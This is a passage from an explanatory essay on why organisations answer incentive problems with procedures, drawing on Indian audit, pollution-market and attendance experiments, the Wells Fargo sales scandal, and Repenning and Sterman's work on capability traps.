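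Duflo and colleagues followed the reform for only two years. They warn that its effects could fade, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### A market for pollution in Surat

The audit reform improved both the regulator's information and the auditors' incentives. A later experiment in the Gujarati city of Surat shows more clearly what information achieves by itself. In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) studied 318 large plants, most of them textile factories burning coal or similar fuel. All the plants they surveyed already had some of the legally required pollution-control equipment, yet about 30% exceeded the limit. An inspector can easily see whether a filter is installed, but it is much harder to know how well the plant runs it between visits.

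The regulator ordered all 318 plants to install devices that measure emissions continuously. In an earlier randomised trial, these devices alone had made no difference to emissions. They provided far more information than occasional visits, but the law allowed the regulator to penalise a plant only on the basis of samples taken in person. This is consistent with Holmström's analysis of contracts, in which an informative signal affects behaviour only if consequences depend on it.

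The regulator then put 162 of the plants, chosen at random, into a market for the right to emit particles. It capped their total emissions and issued tradable permits for one kilogram each, giving the plants 80% of them and auctioning the rest. After each period of four to six weeks, any plant that had emitted more than its permits allowed paid 200 rupees for each extra kilogram. The regulator took the fine from a deposit the plant had made, so it did not have to start a new case each time.

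Suppose a permit to emit one kilogram sells for 12 rupees. A plant that can cut its emissions for 8 rupees per kilogram will do so and sell the permits it no longer needs, gaining 4 rupees on each. A plant that would have to spend 20 rupees will buy permits instead and save 8. Every kilogram a plant emits costs it 12 rupees, because it must either buy a permit or give up the chance to sell one. Total emissions stay within the limit, and the plants that can cut most cheaply do most of the cutting.

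Both groups of plants had the monitors, but those in the market emitted 20–30% less than those under the old rules. The estimate is a range because some monitors failed to send data and the researchers had to fill the gaps. Plants held enough permits in 99% of cases, whereas only 66% had met the old limits before the experiment. Greenstone and colleagues also estimate that trading cut the plants' cost of reaching any given level of emissions by 11%.

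Not all of the fall in emissions came from better enforcement. The first limit on total emissions turned out to be stricter than the rules for the other plants, and the regulator lowered it further, from 280 tons a month to 170, partly because permits were cheap. The experiment compares two whole systems of regulation. The clearest evidence about the effect of information comes from the earlier trial, in which plants had the monitors but faced no new consequences.

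### Paying teachers and penalising nurses

Two attendance schemes in India show how much the effect of a consequence depends on who applies it. The first was in village schools that Seva Mandir, a non-governmental organisation, ran in Rajasthan. Each school had one teacher, so it closed when the teacher stayed away, and in August 2003 teachers were absent 44% of the time. Seva Mandir had already tried occasional visits, reports from village workers, reprimands and threats of dismissal.

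Duflo, Hanna and Ryan evaluated a different approach in *Incentives Work* (2012). Seva Mandir gave a camera to the teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools, and a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The camera recorded a date and time that the teacher couldn't alter. A day counted only if the photographs were taken at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

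Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month if they attended for ten days or fewer, and 50 rupees for each further day. For 20 days they earned 1,000 rupees, the same as the fixed salary of teachers in the 56 comparison schools. The comparison teachers were still told that they had to attend regularly and could lose their jobs if they didn't, but Seva Mandir dismissed nobody during the study.

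Duflo, Hanna and Ryan found that teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time over 30 months, compared with 42% in the comparison schools. When schools were open, surprise visitors found these teachers teaching as often as the comparison teachers, so they did not offset their better attendance by neglecting their pupils. After a year, test scores in their schools were 0.17 standard deviations higher.

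The teachers received the camera and the new pay together, so the experiment alone cannot show whether they were responding to the money or to the daily record. To separate the two, the researchers modelled how teachers' daily attendance responded as the reward for coming in changed within each month. A teacher who has attended only five days by the last week cannot get past ten, so he earns nothing extra by coming in. On the first day of the next month, his attendance starts to count again. With the reward set to zero, the model closely predicted attendance in the comparison schools, which suggests that the money could account for the whole difference. That conclusion depends on the model being right, but the model also predicted attendance well when Seva Mandir later changed the pay scheme.

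The other scheme concerned government nurses who were often missing from public health centres. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, 2008) describes how a non-governmental organisation recorded the nurses' attendance and the government began to punish the worst offenders. The scheme worked extremely well at first, so the nurses evidently could come to work and did respond to penalties. After a few months, however, the local health administration let them claim more and more "exempt days", on which their absence did not count against them. Banerjee and colleagues found that eighteen months after the scheme began, it no longer had any effect.

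| | Teachers | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Non-governmental organisation | Government |
| Who recorded attendance | Pupils, with tamper-proof cameras | A non-governmental organisation |
| What absence cost | 50 rupees a day, by a fixed rule, down to a minimum salary | Punishment for the worst offenders |
| Who could excuse absence | The organisation, if a camera broke | Local health administrators |
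| Effect on attendance | Absence halved over 30 months | A large improvement at first, then none |

The attendance records worked, but a nurse who missed ten of her 20 working days could still avoid punishment if an administrator declared those days exempt. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that getting nurses to work was a low priority for the administration, and that supervisors quickly undermine incentives when they have any discretion over them. The scheme gave nurses a reason to attend without giving administrators a reason to enforce it, and the same problem arose with the team lead's lenient auditors.

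The two schemes differed in job security as well as discretion. The teachers had contracts that Seva Mandir renewed each year, and many qualified people wanted their jobs. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan point out that government teachers in many countries are politically strong enough to resist stricter attendance rules. Government nurses might have been able to defeat even an automatic pay deduction.

Better attendance also achieved less in the health centres than in the schools. More nurses came to work, but the number of patients did not rise. Centres had an average of fewer than one patient at any given time, whereas two years earlier they had averaged two or three.

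## Why decision-makers prefer to change procedures

The administrators in Rajasthan who excused the nurses' absences had little to gain by enforcing attendance. The people who choose an organisation's remedies also have their own incentives. A new procedure can be the best choice for the manager who proposes it even if it barely reduces how often the failure occurs.

### The proposer's payoffs

Suppose a firm asks its head of operations to stop faulty products reaching customers. She can propose a new review procedure or new bonus rules. The procedure is worth 1 to the firm, earns her 3 in credit with her superiors and causes no conflict. The bonus rules are worth 6 to the firm, but they earn her only 1 in credit and cause her 4 in conflict with colleagues who would lose money. She nets 3 from the procedure and 1 − 4 = −3 from the bonus rules, so she proposes the procedure, and the firm gains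 5 less than it could have.

| What changes | Her net from the procedure | Her net from the bonus rules | What she proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | −3 | Procedure |
| Nobody objects to the bonus rules | 3 | 1 | Procedure |
| She values the firm's gain as much as her own | 4 | 3 | Procedure |
| Her credit equals the value to the firm | 1 | 2 | Bonus rules |

With these numbers, a manager proposes the procedure even if she is loyal or faces no opposition. The firm would get the better proposal if it gave her credit for what each remedy is worth, but that is often hard to tell, even afterwards.

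### Authority and opposition

The example assumes that she can propose either remedy, but in many organisations she could propose only the process fix. A head of training can add a course and a safety officer can add a form, but someone else decides pay, promotion and targets. If each manager does what she can within her own job, the organisation may answer an incentive problem with one process fix after another. A manager could ask whoever sets the bonuses to change them, but she would use up goodwill on a request that they may well refuse.

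Changing payoffs also makes some people worse off, and they usually know it. Suppose the head of operations does have the authority, but her colleagues block half of all such proposals. She suffers the conflict either way and gets the credit only if the change goes through, so her expected payoff falls to 0.5 − 4 = −3.5. The firm's expected gain from the proposal is still 3, three times what the procedure is worth. Customers would receive fewer faulty products and might support her, but they have no say in how the firm pays its staff.

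A firm can reduce some of this opposition by protecting workers' pay. When Safelite introduced its piece rate, it guaranteed installers roughly their old wage, so the slower ones had less reason to fight the change. Such guarantees cost money, though, and the manager who wants the change may not control the budget.

### Credit and blame

Superiors find it easier to give credit for things they can see. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models a version of this problem, in which a government seeking re-election divides its spending between counterterrorism measures that voters can observe and measures they can't. In the model, the government spends more on the visible measures than would be best for voters.

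Suppose a million spent on guards at railway stations prevents one injury, while a million spent on informers prevents three. Voters can see the guards, but the government cannot show them the informers without ruining the informers' work. Even if voters know that informers are more effective, they can't check whether the government has recruited any, so it has a reason to hire too many guards.

Something similar can happen inside a firm. A training course has a launch date, an attendance list and certificates. The sponsor of a better bonus rule may only be able to point to faults that didn't happen, which her superiors may put down to luck. The comparison is loose because a chief executive can read a bonus rule whenever he likes, but its effects may be just as hard for him to see.

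A documented procedure may also protect its sponsor if something goes wrong. Suppose a serious failure would normally bring the head of operations 20 units of blame, but only 5 if she could show that she had introduced a review. With the review, the chance of a failure is 10% a year, so her expected blame is 0.5 units a year. With new bonus rules, the chance is only 4%, but she has no paperwork to defend herself with, so her expected blame is 0.8. She therefore expects less blame with the review, although failures are two and a half times as common. This depends on her superiors accepting the paperwork as a defence. If they judged her only by whether failures occurred, her expected blame would be 2 with the review and 0.8 with the bonus rules.

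### Looking like an organisation that works

Outsiders can also reward an organisation for its procedures. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt structures that outsiders regard as proper because doing so brings legitimacy and support. These structures need not improve the work, and organisations often keep their official procedures separate from what staff actually do.

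In *Capability Traps*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) applied this kind of reasoning to governments in poor countries. They use the term *isomorphic mimicry* for when an organisation copies the outward form of others that work well elsewhere, which hides its continuing failure to do its job. A ministry might adopt a model procurement law while its officials go on awarding contracts to their friends. The ministry can then attract praise and foreign aid without making officials obey the law.

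Pritchett and colleagues' *Looking Like a State* (2012) gives examples from countries the researchers know well, including India. In 1996, a survey of rural schools in several states there found 48% of teachers absent. The government later launched a national programme that expanded school budgets, buildings, hiring and teacher training. Enrolment rose and many buildings improved, but when the surveyors returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48%.

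Mozambique adopted new public finance laws and a modern information system. On a scorecard that aid donors use, it scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. It averaged a B for its laws and formal systems but a C for how officials used them. Officials complained that nobody had asked them what system they needed. In Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission built a state-of-the-art courthouse that the courts used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

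To see how common such stagnation is, Pritchett and colleagues estimated how fast states had become better at carrying out their policies. They scored each country from 1 (Somalia) to 10 (Singapore) and assumed, generously, that it had started at 1 at independence. Myanmar scored 2.5 on one index after 60 years, a gain of 0.025 a year. At that pace it would need another 300 years (7.5/0.025) to reach Singapore's level. For the 15 weakest states, the average across three indices was 672 years.

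These figures are rough. The estimate for Haiti ranges from 583 to 4,080 years depending on the index, and a country's pace of progress can change. Slow progress is also not evidence that mimicry caused it. Pritchett and colleagues say they are explaining how states can keep failing while appearing to reform, and they leave the deeper causes to others.

Pritchett and colleagues' account of why reformers and donors like training is closer to the head of operations' problem. Training is nearly always a plausible remedy, because staff in a failing organisation usually lack some skills. Donors can report at the end of the year how many sessions they paid for, even if the service has not improved. Pritchett and colleagues also repeat a joke from the aid business that training is attractive because you can hire a friend as the consultant. A more modest policy that officials could carry out tends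 to look unprofessional. If officials are profiting from the failure, a reformer who attacks its causes may also find few allies.

They accept that copying is sensible where a problem has the same technical solution everywhere, as with vaccines. Terence Wood, a researcher on aid and governance, thinks their criticism still goes too far. In Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), he objects that ratings of government give too grim a picture, because health and education have improved in most of the least developed countries. He suggests that borrowed institutions may help states govern well enough for some progress, even if they don't produce good government. School enrolment in India rose even though many teachers were absent, which is consistent with his view.

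Wood also doubts the alternative that Pritchett and colleagues favour, in which donors pay governments for measured results and let them choose the methods. This would be a payoff fix, since a government could no longer earn aid by passing a model law. Wood expects that political constraints would stop the worst-governed countries from improving any faster, so those countries would lose aid.

### Sales goals at Wells Fargo

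Staff at Wells Fargo, an American bank, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank spent 14 years on training, monitoring and dismissals before it abolished the sales goals that encouraged the misconduct. The fullest account is the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Four of its independent directors oversaw the investigation, and a law firm interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents.

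The Wells Fargo directors who investigated the sales scandal had their own reputations to protect. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) described the investigation as only nominally independent. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, judged that it had failed to get at the root causes. Carrie Tolstedt, the executive the directors blamed most, declined to give an interview, and her lawyers rejected the findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal*. The emails, dates and figures that the directors published are therefore better evidence than how they divided the blame.

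Tolstedt ran the bank's regional branches from 2002 and its whole retail division from 2007. The division set goals for how many products, such as accounts and credit cards, each region should sell, and kept raising them until 2013. Managers called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. The bank ranked its staff by sales, and those who fell short risked public shaming, poor reviews or dismissal.

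Bonuses mattered less than pressure to sell. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. The lawyers read the files on 1,341 employees who had left after investigations, and found frequent mentions of pressure to sell but few of bonuses. Those employees had reason to excuse themselves, and the lawyers did not choose the files at random. Still, the files suggest that changing only the bonuses would have left most of the pressure in place.

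### The warnings, from 2002 to 2012

In 2002, the bank's investigators found that almost everyone at a Colorado branch had cheated in a sales promotion, in some cases by issuing debit cards without customers' consent. A task force of managers, personnel staff, investigators and lawyers decided to educate employees better and then hold them "strictly accountable". The bank introduced ethics training, checks for suspicious sales and some changes to its bonus plans, but it kept its sales goals.

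The number of cases rose from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. In August 2004, a manager in the investigations group reported that staff felt they could not meet their goals honestly and cheated because they feared for their jobs. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the goals and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them. The manager also noted that two other banks had far fewer such dismissals after revising their incentives.

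The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer, personnel staff and the division's head of sales development, among others. The directors found no evidence that anyone passed it further up. Four months later, a task force sent Tolstedt a memorandum about its work but left out the report's contents. She may never have seen the recommendation, but she understood the danger, writing in an email that year that a bank was "asking for trouble" if it encouraged the wrong products and then rewarded staff for daily sales alone.

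In 2011, the division's head of personnel started a project to find out what was driving the misconduct. In 2012, the project's leader advised Tolstedt's team to stop raising the goals, abolish tellers' goals for referring customers, and consider changing the bonus plan. The division kept the referral goals and lowered its overall goals slightly for 2013, to a level that was still unattainable. The project's most substantial results were more training and a report card on sales quality.

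Regional managers were asking for changes to payoffs too. In August 2012, one suggested to Tolstedt that the bank stop rewarding staff for selling second current accounts to existing customers, but she did not agree to test this until 2016. When Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, took her concerns about the goals to Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him.

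Loughlin then questioned Matthew Raphaelson, who set the goals under Tolstedt. In October 2012, Raphaelson wrote to him that low goals lower performance and "high goals increase the percentage of cheating", a saying he attributed to the investor Charlie Munger. Loughlin had no power to give the division orders. He wondered in reply whether the bank should give branches a revenue target and let them work out how to meet it, but added that he was only thinking out loud.

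Staff also found ways round the new checks. The bank gave no credit for a new account unless it held at least $100, so some bankers briefly moved a customer's money into it from another account. Others replaced customers' telephone numbers with false ones so that the bank's survey callers could not reach anyone who might complain. One branch manager's scheme led to the deletion of at least 192 numbers. These bankers still had to meet their sales goals, so they falsified the information the checks relied on.

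### How the goals ended

In late 2013, the *Los Angeles Times* published articles about Wells Fargo's sales culture. The bank's retail division lowered its sales goals again, changed some bonuses and expanded its monitoring. By February 2015, the bank's risk managers had downgraded sales practices from a high risk to a medium one. In May, the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank.

The board's risk committee had asked for the total number of dismissals across the division. Tolstedt told it that month that one investigation had led to 230 dismissals, and blamed deliberate misconduct by individuals, not the sales goals. The head of investigations had counted more than 1,200 departures for sales misconduct in each of 2013 and 2014, but during a telephone call executives cut an estimate of the dismissal rate from the presentation. The directors concluded that Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's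 risk officer, had probably argued for the cut with Tolstedt's support.

John Stumpf, the chief executive, challenged Tolstedt that summer to try running the division without sales goals, but left the decision to her. On 8 September 2016, the bank settled with the City Attorney and two federal regulators. One of the regulators, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, identified in its order 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers might not have authorised. The directors only then learned that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for sales misconduct since 2011. Five days after the settlement, the bank announced that it would abolish product sales goals in January, and the board pressed it to bring the date forward to 1 October.

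Conditions in the branches had already improved by then. Departures for sales misconduct had fallen from 447 in the last quarter of 2013 to 162 in the first quarter of 2016. The share of new accounts that customers had put money into had risen from below 80% in 2012 to above 95%. The bank had lowered its goals and increased its monitoring over the same period, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed. They do suggest that some improvement was possible before the bank removed the goals. Some of the fall in departures may also reflect weaker detection at first, because the bank paused its proactive monitoring for a time from late 2013.

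### Which explanations fit the bank

Limited authority explains much of what the bank's specialists did. Personnel staff, investigators and lawyers could train, monitor and discipline people, but they could not change the goals. Several of them identified the incentives as a problem and recommended changing them, but the bank adopted mostly their procedural advice. Limited authority doesn't explain the behaviour of Tolstedt and Raphaelson, who had the authority to lower the goals but were reluctant to use it.

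Senior executives also resisted changing the sales goals, although regional managers and many of their staff wanted them lowered. According to Wells Fargo's report, Tolstedt was "scared to death" that changing one January sales campaign would hurt the whole year's figures, and Raphaelson feared that fewer bad accounts would mean fewer good ones. One member of Tolstedt's team recalled talk of abolishing the goals in 2012, but believed that most colleagues expected Stumpf to refuse. Stumpf had praised Tolstedt for record sales per customer, so she risked losing standing as well as revenue.

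Russ Anderson was in much the same position as Gujarat's pollution auditors. Her job was to identify risks in the retail division, but she reported directly to Tolstedt, who ran it, and only secondarily to the bank's central risk staff. The bank later had thousands of risk employees report to the chief risk officer instead. This looks like a process fix on an organisation chart, but it also changed who could reward or punish those employees for raising a problem.

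Some evidence suggests that executives earned credit for visible activity. In December 2014, Loughlin told the chair of the risk committee that Tolstedt had made very good changes and that there was a "good story" to tell. Two months later, he and the head of personnel advised the board not to cut anyone's pay over sales practices, because the division had taken appropriate action. A year after that, they recommended cutting some managers' incentive pay by 1% to 3%. Executives who kept the goals and added procedures had therefore lost very little. This does not prove that they chose the procedures to win credit.

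The evidence that decision-makers change procedures to avoid blame is weaker. The bank's auditors repeatedly rated its controls "effective", explaining that staff were detecting misconduct and dismissing those responsible. The auditors felt it was not their job to ask why so many people were cheating. This gave them some defence against blame, but the directors cite no document in which anyone proposed training or monitoring for that purpose.

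Meyer and Rowan's argument about outside approval does not fit the early years well, because the bank designed its first ethics training in response to its own investigations. The argument might apply better from 2013, when executives were hiring consultants and preparing documents for regulators, but little direct evidence shows that they sought approval for the form of their controls. It is harder to rule out that executives sincerely misjudged the problem, because Stumpf took the dismissal of about 1% of staff a year as a sign that the other 99% were behaving properly.

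Through the settlements of September 2016, the directors learned how many people the bank had dismissed, and the goals became a public embarrassment. For the directors, either the new information or the embarrassment could explain the speed of the decision. New information is a less likely explanation for the executives, since several of them had known about the roughly 1,000 dismissals a year since at least 2013.

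### What the decision-makers lost

After the settlements, Stumpf resigned and gave up about $69 million in shares and past pay, and Tolstedt lost about $66 million in shares and options. The board dismissed Raphaelson, Russ Anderson and two regional managers. In all, it recovered or withheld more than $180 million from senior executives. These losses came too late to affect how the executives had handled the goals, though their successors could see what had happened to them.

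The penalties that regulators later sought from the people responsible for controls mostly disappeared. In January 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), which supervises national banks, issued final decisions against Russ Anderson and two former auditors. It found that Russ Anderson had failed to credibly challenge the bank's incentive pay programme between 2013 and 2016, and ordered her to pay $10 million. Banking Dive reports penalties of $7 million for the former chief auditor, David Julian, and $1.5 million for his colleague Paul McLinko.

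All three contested the decisions. In April, the OCC (2025) settled with Julian for $100,000 and with McLinko for $50,000. Neither man admitted the allegations, according to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025). Reg Report's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order resulting from sales practice misconduct* (2025) describes how Russ Anderson signed a consent order in November that in effect replaced the January order. She paid nothing, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. Together, the three penalties fell from $18.5 million to $150,000, less than 1% of the original total. The OCC settled Russ Anderson's case shortly before a federal court was due to hear her appeal, so it may have settled more because it risked losing in court than because it had changed its mind about what she did.

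The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had more success with Wells Fargo itself. In 2018 it capped the bank's size in an enforcement action. The bank had to show that it had made its governance and risk management effective, and to complete two outside reviews. These were largely demands for better procedures, but the bank had an incentive to meet them because it could not grow beyond the cap until it did. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reports that in June 2025 the Federal Reserve let the bank grow beyond $1.95 trillion in assets. On 5 March 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the action, after remedial work that had taken nearly a decade.

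## Why the wrong diagnosis persists

Managers may add procedures to protect themselves or impress outsiders, but many who sincerely want a failure to stop also keep adding them after the first few have achieved little. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, argue that experience often misleads such managers because, at first, the wrong remedy improves results and the right one worsens them. They base this on more than a dozen case studies, in industries such as chemicals, telecommunications and cars, and on a model of how work and improvement compete for people's time.

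### Working harder and working smarter

In the model, a manager's staff produce less than she wants. Their output is the hours they spend on production multiplied by what each hour yields, which Repenning and Sterman call the *capability* of the process. Capability rises when staff maintain machines or remove the causes of defects. It falls when they stop, because machines wear out and procedures go out of date.

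The manager can get people to *work harder*, for example by asking for overtime, which raises output at once but only while the extra effort lasts. Or she can get them to *work smarter* by giving them time to improve the process. An hour of improvement can make every later hour more productive, but the benefit takes a few months to appear for something as simple as a machine tool and can take several years for something as complex as product development. Repenning and Sterman call both *balancing* loops because each brings output back towards the target.

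People can work only so much overtime. If the manager keeps up the pressure, they take *shortcuts*, skipping maintenance, training or documentation to free time for production. This also closes the gap quickly, since a machine rarely breaks down on the day someone skips its service.

The harm comes later, through the *reinvestment* loop. Less improvement lowers capability, which widens the gap and leaves people even less time for improvement. This loop is *reinforcing*, meaning it amplifies whatever is already happening, so it can also help the organisation. As capability rises, people meet their targets sooner and have more time for improvement.

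Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, 32 on production and 8 on maintenance. It makes 10 units per hour of production, or 320 a week. Wear reduces that hourly rate by 4% a week, and each hour of maintenance restores 0.05 units per hour, so the 8 hours exactly offset the wear. The table shows weekly output if the team changes its maintenance hours and spends the rest of the 40 on production.

| Weeks since the change | Maintenance cut to 2 hours | Maintenance kept at 8 hours | Maintenance raised to 12 hours |
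|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 380 | 320 | 280 |
| 4 | 337 | 320 | 301 |
| 12 | 270 | 320 | 334 |
| 26 | 194 | 320 | 372 |
| 52 | 129 | 320 | 403 |

Cutting maintenance raises output for the first six weeks, while adding maintenance lowers it for the first nine. A manager who compared the two after a month would choose the cut. Repenning and Sterman found the same patterns in their own simulations and call them "better-before-worse" and "worse-before-better".

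The table leaves out the reinvestment loop because it assumes the team sticks to its new hours. Six weeks after the cut, output is 318, just below where it started. The team can raise it to 335 by dropping the last two hours of maintenance, but two weeks later output is down to 309 and there is no maintenance left to cut. Repenning and Sterman call this the *capability trap*.

### How pressure appears to work

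A manager has to decide whether the process or the people are to blame for low output. Most people look for causes close to their effects, so they may blame the worker standing beside a defective part when the cause was maintenance missed months earlier. Psychologists use the term *fundamental attribution error* for the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character when their situation would explain it better. They still argue about how fundamental it is and whether it is always an error.

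Suppose the manager decides that her staff are slacking and pressures each of them for six more hours' worth of production a week. They find two hours by taking shorter breaks and browsing the web less, and the other four by skipping training and maintenance. She sees production rise by the amount she wanted and concludes that each of them had been wasting six hours a week, when the true figure was two. When capability falls some months later, she is likely to think that they have slacked off again and need more pressure. Repenning and Sterman call this a *self-confirming attribution error*.

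Her staff have little reason to correct her. Like the cutters in Sialkot who misled the owners about the new die, they would be worse off if they revealed what they know. If she discovers the shortcuts herself, she may take them as proof that she can't trust her staff, and add reports and checks. These take up more of their time, which makes the shortcuts harder to avoid. One project manager told the researchers that when his part of a project fell behind, his boss made him phone in a report every hour. His team was already working around the clock, and the calls took time away from the problem. The team solved it soon afterwards, and the boss took this as confirmation that he had been right to step in.

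This helps to explain why organisations go through one improvement programme after another. Many programmes never start because staff who are already behind have no time for them. If staff do make time for one, production drops before the benefits arrive. Managers conclude that the method doesn't work and look for another, which fails in the same way. They may never learn whether any of the methods would have worked, and their staff become cynical about the next programme.

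Over time, the trap can also change people's incentives. Firms that depend on last-minute rescues tend to promote the rescuers, who then favour people like themselves. An engineer who prevents a crisis has nothing to show for it. One at a car company complained that "nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened", a remark Repenning and Sterman used as the title of their paper.

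### Two programmes at a carmaker

*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) compares two programmes in a division of an American carmaker that designed and made electronic components. The same executive led both, but one was a great success and the other failed to achieve most of its aims. Repenning interviewed 56 people about the programmes, from senior executives to machine operators.

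The successful programme aimed to cut the time products spent in the factory. Before it began, managers judged line supervisors every day on output per worker. Supervisors kept large stocks of half-finished parts so that a breakdown at one machine would not stop the next, and some built up secret stocks. If the schedule called for 700 units and the line could make 800, they ran 800 every day to protect their figures. The stocks hid faults, because a machine could make many bad parts before anyone tried to use one.

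The executive found that one product took 18 days to pass through the plant, and that workers added value to it for only 0.5% of that time, or about two hours. His staff made every plant calculate this share, then trained almost all the engineers, supervisors and operators in a new way of managing production. Between 1988 and 1995, the average time to pass through a plant fell from about 15 days to less than one. The plants needed so much less space for stock that the division no longer needed two of its five planned factories.

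After this success, the company put him in charge of the whole division, and he set out to speed up product development. The new process required engineers to settle customers' requirements before starting detailed design, and to document designs on a shared "bookshelf" so other teams could reuse them. Senior managers reviewed each project at the end of every phase. None of the engineers Repenning interviewed thought the programme had made a material difference to their work.

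Managers blamed the engineers' lack of discipline. The programme's leader suggested that Western engineers were less disciplined than Japanese or German ones. The engineers mostly liked the new process but said they had no time for it, because it was added to their existing work. One said that missing a launch date was the only thing the company would "shoot you" for. Engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liar's club", and some reported phases as complete when they weren't.

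This was partly an incentive problem. An engineer who documented a design lost time on her own project, while the benefit went to other teams later. The new reviews and software did not change the penalty for a late launch. But execution was also a problem, because the engineers on the first pilot projects lacked computers powerful enough for the new design software and had almost nothing on the bookshelf to reuse.

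Repenning and Sterman's own explanation is broader than incentives. They argue that managers' beliefs, the pressure to produce and the delay before improvement produces results reinforce one another. In their view, delay was the main difference between the two programmes. Manufacturing cycles never exceeded a month, so early gains appeared quickly and freed time for more improvement. Development projects took more than three years. By the time any benefits appeared, the staff, technology and organisation would also have changed, so nobody could be sure what had caused the benefits. On this account, rewarding engineers for documenting their designs might still have failed unless the division had also given them time to do it.

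Two programmes in one company cannot show how common the trap is. The researchers chose them because one had clearly succeeded and the other had not, and knowing how a programme ended may change how people remember it. The researchers also built the model from these two cases, so its fit with them is not an independent test. Delay was not the only difference between the programmes; the shortage of suitable computers was another. Simulations can show that the loops would produce a trap if they worked as the model assumes, but not how strong each loop is in a real firm.

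### Practising the delay

If managers fall into the trap because they don't expect results to get worse first, letting them experience this in advance might help. The chemicals company Du Pont tried this after discovering in 1991 that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the leaders in its industry. Its plants were also in working order 10–15% less of the time. A team turned a model of the problem into a game in which players run a plant for a few hours. Players who cut planned maintenance keep costs down for a while before the plant deteriorates, while those who increase it see costs rise before they fall.

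Repenning and Sterman report that direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants with the programme in place by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants without it. But nobody assigned plants to the programme at random, and the workshops also set up teams to make improvements, so the game may explain only part of the difference.

BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the managers had seen this happen in the game and carried on. One team of workers stopped the refinery from burning off butane as waste. The job took two weeks and cost $5,000, and it saved $1.5 million a year. Members of the team had known how to do it for eight years. Repenning and Sterman conclude that they had not done it only because they believed they had no time or resources for improvement and could not make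 a difference.

But incentives may have contributed to the refinery's wider recovery. BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, which gave the people who stayed a strong reason to make it worth saving. Another company bought it in 1998.

### Overlooking what could be removed

Managers may also add procedures because removing something doesn't occur to them. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments on this tendency. In one, participants had to make a Lego structure strong enough to hold a heavy brick. Its roof rested on a single block at one corner. They could earn a dollar, less ten cents for each piece they added. The best solution was to remove the block and let the roof rest on the layer below. Only 41% did so, compared with 61% when the instructions also mentioned that removing pieces was free.

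The reminder gave participants no new way to earn money, so it probably worked by bringing removal to mind. In other experiments, people had to make a pattern on a computer screen symmetrical. They missed the solution of removing squares more often when they were also doing a second task. Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. When a new university president asked for suggestions, only 11% of the replies proposed getting rid of something.

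For the team lead in the hypothetical firm, the sign-off form meant adding a step, while excusing delays meant removing a penalty. A busy manager might think of the form first and stop there. This can explain only some wrong diagnoses, since many incentive fixes, such as audits and new bonuses, are also additions. Moving Lego bricks is also much simpler than changing a bonus rule, which people usually defend.

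### Individuals and systems

A similar argument has divided researchers who apply psychology to public policy. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent years designing ways to help individuals make better decisions, and now think this was a mistake. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), they distinguish the *i-frame*, which treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, from the *s-frame*, which focuses on the rules and institutions people live under. They argue that attention to individuals has drawn support away from changes to the system.

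The distinction between policies that target individuals ("i-frame" policies) and policies that change the system is close to the one between process fixes and payoff fixes, but not the same. The two match for a carbon tax, which changes both the system and people's payoffs, and for calorie labels, which target individuals and leave prices alone. But Chater and Loewenstein also count paying people to go to the gym as an i-frame policy, although it changes their payoffs.

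Chater and Loewenstein use obesity to show how a problem's history can help locate its cause. Obesity has varied greatly over time and between places, and people who migrate often take on the obesity levels of their new home. Researchers often attribute obesity to people's tendency to put present pleasure ahead of future health, but Chater and Loewenstein know of no evidence that this tendency has varied in the same way. A weakness that people have everywhere cannot by itself explain why obesity is more common in some places than in others. The same reasoning applies to a firm where errors doubled after a new bonus plan, since its staff are unlikely to have become twice as careless.

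Chater and Loewenstein also point to the modest results of *nudges*, which change how a choice is presented without limiting people's options. One example is enrolling staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Studies in academic journals report an average effect of 8.7 percentage points. But across 126 trials by two American government teams, covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4. Selective publication appears to explain about 70% of the difference.

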